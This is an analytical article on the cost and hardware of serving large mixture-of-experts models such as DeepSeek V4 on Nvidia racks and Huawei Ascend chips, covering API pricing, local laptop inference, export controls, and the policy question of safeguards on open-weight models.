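Long contexts change the limits again because each conversation's cache takes up more memory. In February 2026 LMSYS ran DeepSeek-R1 with 128,000-token prompts and 8,000-token answers on the GB300 NVL72, whose chips have 288 GB of memory, compared with 192 GB on the GB200. Throughput was 226 tokens per second per chip, compared with 148 on the GB200. Stored at one byte per number, each conversation's cache takes up about 4.8 GB, so in practice a GB300 chip can hold about 36 conversations and a GB200 chip about 20. At 23 tokens per second per user, 36 conversations would yield about 830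 tokens per second on a decode chip, so the 226 is probably an average that also counts the prefill chips.

With 36 conversations on each of 16 chips, an expert receives only 18 tokens per step. Reaching 300 tokens per expert would require 9,600 conversations and 46 TB of cache, more than twice the memory of the entire rack. LMSYS spread the experts over up to 32 chips, which still helps because each chip holds and reads fewer weights. Multi-token prediction raised each user's speed from 23 to 43 tokens per second at nearly the same total throughput.

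### Costs measured by InferenceX

The results so far come from the software's own developers. SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open benchmark that repeatedly tests many combinations of chips, models and serving software. Nvidia and AMD provide machines and their engineers help tune the setups, so the benchmark isn't entirely independent of the vendors. Its cost figures assume a large cloud company that owns its chips and keeps them busy.

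In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) put the cost of serving DeepSeek V4 Pro on the GB300 NVL72 at $0.156 per million output tokens in June 2026. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. The figure applies to 8,000 input tokens, 1,000 output tokens and an interactivity of 50 tokens per second per user.

Like SGLang's $0.20, the $0.156 probably leaves out prefill. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) calculates output throughput per chip for a disaggregated system by counting only the decode chips. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* lists GB300 runs from May 2026 with the same input and output lengths, including one with 4 prefill and 24 decode chips and another with 24 prefill and 8 decode chips. Counting every chip would raise the output cost by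 17% in the first case and quadruple it in the second.

Later InferenceX pages give costs per million total tokens, including input. The next table compares a rack with an ordinary machine that has eight B300 chips of the same generation.

| V4 Pro workload | Tokens per second per user | B300, 8 chips | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 71 | $0.26 | $0.07 |
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 129 | $0.51 | $0.18 |
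| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 187 | $1.16 | $1.28 |
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 200 | $1.41 | $2.10 |
| Coding agents | 90 | $0.029 | $0.007 |
| Coding agents | 155 | $0.091 | $0.032 |
| Coding agents | 220 | $0.166 | $0.112 |

The first three rows come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, the fourth from its *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, and the rest from its comparison of the two systems on recorded coding sessions. In the fixed-length test, the rack is nearly four times cheaper at 71 tokens per second per user but loses its advantage below 187. At 187, the B300 machine serves about one conversation at a time. Patel and colleagues had found the same pattern with DeepSeek-R1. A GB200 chip produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 chip in an eight-chip server at 60 tokens per second per user, but had almost no advantage at 130.

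Costs per total token look very low because most of the tokens are input. The fixed-length test has nine total tokens for every output token, so $0.07 per million total tokens amounts to about $0.60 per million output tokens if the whole cost is assigned to output. In the coding sessions, the median V4 Pro request has 88,000 input tokens, most of them cached, and 413 output tokens.

The rankings for agents are also unstable. Another SemiAnalysis comparison lists the GB300 at $0.09 at 159 tokens per second per user, about three times the table's figure at 155, and the older B200 at $0.06. At 50 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists the GB300 at $0.011, 54% more than the B200. The pages give figures from different dates, and the software changes quickly. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Says Blackwell Software Optimizations Cut DeepSeek V4 Token Costs* reports Nvidia's claim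 that software alone lowered the cost of V4 on a GB300 rack from about $0.30 to $0.06 per million tokens in roughly a month. By November 2026, *Agentic Inference Costs* listed DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash at $0.001 on both the B300 and the GB300 at 100 tokens per second per user, down 56% on each since October 2.

### When width pays

Shan and colleagues call wide expert parallelism the main reason for the GB300's lead. But in the May runs, the highest throughput came from decode groups of only eight chips. The time to read the weights explains both results. V4 Pro's weights take up about 800 GB. With a large batch, eight GB300 chips each read about 100 GB per step, which takes 12.5 milliseconds at 8 TB/s. If 32 chips shared the weights evenly, each would read its share in about 3 milliseconds.

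At 13 tokens per second per user, where the eight-chip groups did best, a step can last 78 milliseconds, so saving 9 milliseconds matters little. At 50 tokens per second, without multi-token prediction, a step can last only 20 milliseconds. Eight chips then have 7.5 milliseconds left for attention, arithmetic and exchanges, while 32 chips have about 17 and can serve far more users in each step. The setups operators chose fit this estimate. The best GB300 result at 26 tokens per second used EP16, and SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that EP32 raised throughput in the middle of the speed range for coding agents. It also lengthened the wait for the first token, because more simultaneous sessions meant more bursts of uncached prompts.

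At very high speeds, the batch is so small that most experts are unused. Generating a token for a single conversation requires reading only about 25 GB of V4 Pro's weights, which eight chips can do together in 0.4 milliseconds. Most of the remaining time goes to launching operations and waiting for small messages, and adding chips doesn't reduce either. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, an engine that combines all of a model's decode operations into one continuously running program. On GLM-5, another large MoE model, TileRT reached 340 tokens per second using one eight-chip B200 server, compared with 181 for the best GB300 result. But it serves only one request at a time, so it suits customers who pay extra for speed.

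The network sets another limit. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, serves DeepSeek-R1 on H20 chips and compared EP16 with EP32 for decode. According to LMSYS, EP32 was faster with eight conversations per chip (293 tokens per second against 278), but EP16 was faster with 32 (675 against 585). About half of the expert traffic stays inside a node under EP16, compared with only a quarter under EP32.

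The order reverses so early because the H20's arithmetic is slow. With 32 conversations on each of 16 chips, and one guessed token to check per conversation, each expert receives 32 tokens per step, close to the H20's threshold of about 37, so a wider group would mostly add traffic. With eight conversations per chip, each expert receives eight tokens, and halving the weights that each chip reads saves more time than the extra communication adds.

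Ant Group varies the batch size to sell three levels of service. The cheapest runs 48 conversations per chip at about 15 tokens per second each. The fastest runs 12 at about 35 and produces 41% fewer total tokens per chip than the cheapest. Ant Group pairs two prefill nodes with each two-node decode group, so a complete deployment needs only 32 chips.

A fast network is of little use without suitable software. In August 2026, eight-chip machines served MiniMax M3 at a lower cost than either rack. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* explains that no one had tuned wide expert parallelism for the model, and that Dynamo's router could become a bottleneck because its work grows with the number and length of the conversations it tracks. Quilici and colleagues add that there were probably too few simultaneous requests to load all the experts evenly.

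Whether wide expert parallelism is worthwhile often depends on traffic. SGLang's 72-chip decode group reached its published throughput with about 18,000 conversations in progress. An operator with a few hundred would pay less by using one or two nodes, if the model fits. The largest open models increasingly don't. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too big for a single eight-chip B200 server, so its operators have to spread it over several machines even if they have few users.

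## Huawei chips and who can serve these models

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released the production code that runs V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, along with figures from two hours of live traffic. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, most of them cached. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens per second.

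DeepSeek valued one Ascend chip's work at ¥117.9 an hour, compared with ¥318.1 for a competing chip that it did not name. In *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, 赵 (2026) infers that the competing chip is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because the only Nvidia chips DeepSeek's code supports are from that generation.

### What the revenue figures measure

The Ascend reached 33% of the competitor's throughput in prefill and 42% in decode, according to 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026). 大G看科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (2026) gives the prefill rates as 26,000 uncached tokens per second per chip for the Ascend and 78,000 for the competitor. Since 97.2% of the input came from the cache, an Ascend chip that computed 26,000 tokens per second handled about 930,000 input tokens per second in total.

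DeepSeek's prices are roughly consistent with the published revenue of ¥117.9 per chip per hour. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) lists off-peak rates of ¥0.02 per million cached input tokens, ¥1 for uncached input and ¥4 for output. At those rates, a fully loaded prefill chip earns ¥159 an hour, or ¥127 at the 80% load that DeepSeek assumed. A decode chip producing 8,400 tokens per second, a rate taken from DeepSeek's benchmark charts, would earn ¥97 at the same load. A deployment with about 70% of its chips on prefill would average the published figure. On this estimate, about a quarter of the revenue comes from output, whereas 大G看科技 credits all of it to input.

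The figure assumes an 80% load and is based on only two hours of data. It is conservative on price, because it uses off-peak prices although the sample ran from 4 to 6 p.m., when DeepSeek charges double. At peak prices, 大G看科技 estimates the revenue at ¥235.8. The competitor's ¥318.1 is about $47, a quarter more than the $38 that DeepSeek reported in October, so the two disclosures are probably based on different loads or software.

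### Why a much slower chip delivers a third of the output

The gap is wider in the chips' specifications. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* lists 804 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the Ascend 950DT, the version DeepSeek uses, and 4,500 trillion for the B200. The Ascend therefore has 18% of the B200's arithmetic speed but about half its memory bandwidth.

That balance suits decode. An expert needs about 100 tokens to stay busy on the Ascend and 280 on the B200, so the Ascend gets close to its full speed with far fewer conversations. It can also use a slower network. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's experts, an Ascend at peak speed would need about 200 GB/s to hide the transfers behind expert computation alone, while a B200 would need about 1,100 GB/s.

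Huawei's supernodes connect their chips through a fast internal network called UB, and DeepSeek's communication library uses 90 to 95% of UB's physical bandwidth in groups of 8 to 32 chips, according to 赵. Spreading the experts over such a group reduces the weights each chip reads, which matters more on chips with less memory bandwidth. 钛媒体 reports that EP64 beat EP8 at every load in DeepSeek's decode tests. According to DeepSeek's deployment guide, once memory bandwidth is no longer the bottleneck, a wider group only adds communication and waiting.

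钛媒体's contributor also read decode results for both chips from DeepSeek's charts. Both chips ran with EP64 and contexts of 130,000 tokens. The table adds speed per user, which is throughput divided by the number of conversations.

| Conversations per chip | Ascend, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | Ascend as share of B200 | Per user, Ascend | Per user, B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
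| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | 338 | 363 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | 213 | 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | 131 | 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% | 71 | 186 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% | 39 | 108 |

With eight conversations per chip, the Ascend and the B200 run at nearly the same speed. If memory bandwidth were the limit, the Ascend would be only about half as fast as the B200, so fixed delays such as launching operations and exchanging small messages must take up most of each step. As the load grows, the B200 makes more use of its extra arithmetic capacity and bandwidth.

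These ratios compare the chips at equal numbers of conversations, which overstates the Ascend's relative performance because its users get slower replies. At 138 tokens per second per user, interpolation gives about 59 conversations and 8,200 tokens per second on an Ascend chip, compared with about 185 conversations and 25,500 tokens per second on a B200. The Ascend therefore delivers about 32% of the B200's output at the same speed per user.

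That is still well above 18%, and software accounts for part of the difference. 赵 reports that FlashMLA, DeepSeek's attention library, performs 425 trillion operations per second in prefill on the Ascend and 1,350 trillion on the B200. The Ascend figure is 98.5% of the chip's available peak, which must therefore be about 432 trillion. That is roughly half the chip's 8-bit rate, so the library probably computes in 16 bits. On the B200, FlashMLA reaches only 60% of the 16-bit peak of about 2,250 trillion.

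Operators had served models on Ascend chips long before this. *DEEPSERVE*, a paper on a cloud platform for these chips, describes more than a year of production use on a large cluster. But throughput was sometimes lower in live service than in benchmarks. In 2025 slides on serving with the UB network, Tan reports that a trial deployment reached about half of the benchmarked throughput. DeepSeek's production prefill rate is also 13 to 18% below its own benchmark curves.

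### What the chips cost and how many there are

大G看科技 notes that the Ascend pays off if its total cost is less than 37% of the competitor's, since it earns 37% as much revenue. Rents in China meet this condition. A later 中财网 summary gives ¥90,000 a month for an Ascend 950DT machine and ¥335,000 for a B200 machine, a ratio of 27%. If each machine has eight chips, an Ascend rents for about ¥15 an hour and a B200 for about ¥57. The summary wrongly lists the ¥117.9 of revenue as a cost, so its other figures may also be unreliable.

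The advantage depends on how scarce Nvidia's chips are in China. ¥15 is about $2.30, while SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 chip costs a large cloud company $1.86 an hour to own. The $1.86 leaves out the provider's profit, but a company free to buy Blackwell chips would have little reason to choose the Ascend.

For DeepSeek, the number of chips matters more than their price. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) relays a report that the company is ordering 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a data center in Inner Mongolia, despite delivery delays. The order is worth about $2.56 billion, or $16,000 per chip. A chip earning ¥117.9 an hour would recover its purchase price in 38 days, assuming list prices and ignoring the cost of servers, power and buildings. For this workload, the order would match about 59,000 of the competing chips.

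Shan and Patel write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs." They also report that only a fraction of Huawei's chips and memory stacks meet the target specification, so Huawei sells weaker ones as separate versions.

### Access through the API

Most people who use these models don't run them themselves, so their cost depends on what DeepSeek or another host charges. DeepSeek's prices fell steeply before rising again in 2026. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, with the June prices converted from yuan.

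| | Cached input | Uncached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, February 2025 | $0.14 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| V4 Flash, June 2026 | $0.003 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| V4 Flash, from August 2026, off-peak | $0.007 | – | $0.66 |
| V4.1 Flash, from September 2026, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| V4.1 Flash, from September 2026, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 |

Jiang's *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (2026) reports that DeepSeek set off a price war in China in May 2026 with a permanent 75% discount on V4. The price-tracking page *DeepSeek API* lists the June rates. At the end of June, DeepSeek announced that it would double prices at busy times. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares this to electricity markets, where suppliers also use prices to manage limited capacity.

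The larger increase came in August. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reports that V4 Flash's output price rose from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours and to half that at other times. The new rates took effect on August 17. Peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026). V4.1 Flash then brought the input price, but not the output price, back to about its June level.

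The price of a request depends heavily on caching. One example is a request like those in the December sample, with 98,000 input tokens, 97.2% of them cached, and 413 output tokens, the median in SemiAnalysis' coding sessions. It costs about a tenth of a cent off-peak on V4.1 Flash. At R1's prices it would have cost 1.6 cents, about 17 times as much. The same request costs 15% more off-peak than it did on V4 Flash in June, and 2.3 times as much at peak.

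Demand is very high even after the increases. By early December, DeepSeek's models had led the weekly ranking on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies, for six weeks, according to 大G看科技. They processed 100 trillion tokens in a week, more than the other nine entries combined. Low prices have widened access, but the peak surcharge suggests that DeepSeek is short of chips at busy hours, and more customers would worsen the shortage.

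### What an independent operator gets

An API customer also depends on which models the provider keeps offering. DeepSeek retired V4 Flash from its service when it launched V4.1 Flash. Yotta Labs reports that DeepSeek also planned to redirect V4 Pro requests to the new model, but changed its mind. Anyone with the weights and suitable machines can still run V4 Flash. Doubleword, which hosts open models, offers it at $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens.

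Much of what an operator needs is now open. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and on September 30 it released Ascend versions of its main low-level libraries, including those for attention, expert matrices and communication between chips. DeepInfer, the engine that combines them, is available under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. The public version is up to 5% slower overall than the internal one, according to 钛媒体. Chinese companies can use the code to run DeepSeek's models at the same quality on their own Ascend chips, according to 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026).

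To run a complete service with this release, operators still have to supply a KV cache system, deploy prefill and decode separately, and balance load across copies of the model (刘, 2026, *一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本*).

The missing cache system matters most for agents. Suppose an operator charges DeepSeek's off-peak prices, including the low rate for repeated input, but has no cache and recomputes every token. With the December mix, a fully loaded Ascend prefill chip would process 94 million input tokens an hour and earn about ¥4.50, less than a third of its rent. With the cache, it would earn ¥159.

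Doubleword's prices show a similar pattern. Its output price for V4 Flash was less than a third of DeepSeek's off-peak rate, but it charges $0.02 per million cached tokens, about three times DeepSeek's rate for that model. A short question with no cached input costs roughly a third as much at Doubleword as on V4.1 Flash off-peak. The 98,000-token agent request costs more than twice as much at Doubleword, partly because V4.1 Flash has a smaller cache.

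Operators on Nvidia hardware can find open substitutes for the missing parts in Dynamo. Connecting it to DeepInfer still takes engineers who understand both.

### The smallest efficient deployment

DeepSeek runs decode on groups of at least 64 chips. With another 64 for prefill, an operator would need 128 Ascends. Buying them at $16,000 each would cost about $2 million before servers and networking, and renting them would cost about $215,000 a month at the Chinese rates. Many companies, universities and government agencies could afford that. Finding enough users to keep the chips busy is harder, because the decode group serves about 3,800 conversations at once at 138 tokens per second per user.

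An operator could survive with fewer customers. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices and with a working cache, about 10% load would cover the rent, but not staff, storage or the early months with few customers. A small operator would pay several times DeepSeek's cost per token, but DeepSeek's list prices are high enough to cover that. The margin would disappear if competition pushed prices down toward the costs of the largest services.

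Operators also have to add capacity in large steps. *ExpertPlex* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that prefill and decode each need a complete copy of the model, and that operators must combine whole copies in the right proportion. The resulting unit is 352 chips in DeepSeek-V3's original plan, 176 in its later one and 128 in a deployment of Kimi K2. A small cluster cannot achieve the right proportion, and when traffic grows, a large one has to add hundreds of chips at once. One failed chip can also stop an entire unit.

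ExpertPlex tries to shrink these units by letting prefill and decode share one set of experts. This removes most of the duplication, and the operator can add attention chips for either phase one at a time. But long prefill computations would hold up decode. On one model, an expert computation took 18 to 35 microseconds in decode and around 2 milliseconds in prefill. ExpertPlex therefore cuts the work into small tiles and lets decode take over at the end of any tile.

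In tests on two large models, the system handled up to 2.01 times as many requests within its latency targets as ordinary disaggregation did. This is a best case, but it suggests that better software could lower the minimum scale considerably.

### One model on one laptop

Someone running a single conversation doesn't need wide parallelism. *ds4.c*, a program the developer antirez published in 2026, runs the 284-billion-parameter V4 Flash on a MacBook with 128 GB of memory. It shrinks the model to 81 GB by storing the routed experts in about two bits per weight and the rest at higher precision. A single conversation uses only 13 billion parameters per token, so the laptop doesn't have to read most of the model at each step.

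In single test runs, a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip generated 27 tokens per second after a short prompt and 21 after an 11,709-token prompt. A Mac Studio reached 37 and 27. antirez calls the software alpha quality but reports that the compressed model works reliably with coding agents.

The MacBook processes about 250 prompt tokens per second, so 98,000 new tokens would take more than six minutes. The program saves the KV cache to disk, so if 97.2% of the prompt were already cached, the wait would fall to about 11 seconds. The program handles requests one at a time.

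Running day and night, the MacBook would generate about 2.3 million tokens a day, which would cost $1.40 off-peak through V4.1 Flash's API. Few people would buy the laptop to save that much. But a local model is private, works offline, and can't be withdrawn by a provider, though compressing it loses some precision.

### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and DeepSeek's release has strengthened the argument that this policy speeds up the development of substitutes. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the analyst Liu Dingding, who says small teams no longer have to adapt their software to Ascend chips from scratch. Liu concludes that Nvidia must lower its prices or ease its restrictions on sales to China, but the US government sets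 those restrictions.

The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* reports that DeepSeek and Huawei are working together to design future chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. TechNode reports that Huawei Cloud is bringing its Ascend 950 service to overseas markets.

The case for the export controls rests on quantity. Huawei's chips can serve these models, but each does about a third of the work, and Huawei cannot make enough good ones. Chinese companies had rented Nvidia chips abroad to make up the shortfall. 财新网 lists reports from November 2026 that new US restrictions on exports to Southeast Asia and Brazil had stopped this. Serving is also easier than training. 赵 notes reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next model on the upcoming generation of Ascend chips, and calls this a far greater challenge.

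Export controls have not kept China from serving a strong model quickly and cheaply, but they do limit how many people and agents it can serve at once and how much capacity remains for training. More efficient software weakens these limits by letting the same chips do more work.

### Safeguards on open models

A company that offers a model only through an API can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Once the weights are public, each operator decides whether to do any of this, and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Cheap serving makes it easier to become an operator.

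How much this adds to the danger depends on the kind of misuse. Someone who wants a few harmful answers needs only a laptop and a program like ds4, so rules for large clusters wouldn't stop them. Running thousands of unsupervised agents for fraud or hacking takes far more computing capacity. The 128-chip deployment described above serves as many conversations as several thousand MacBooks, and it needs a data center, a chip supplier and usually a cloud company. Governments could require those companies to check their customers and monitor for misuse, which would cover most high-volume use within their borders.

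Defenders of open models can answer that the same independence protects legitimate users. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a government does not have to accept another country's filters or risk losing the service in a dispute. Rules for hosts would preserve much of this protection, but they would work poorly if operators could move to a country without them. Each new supplier of suitable chips or release of code that runs on them gives operators more places to host the models.
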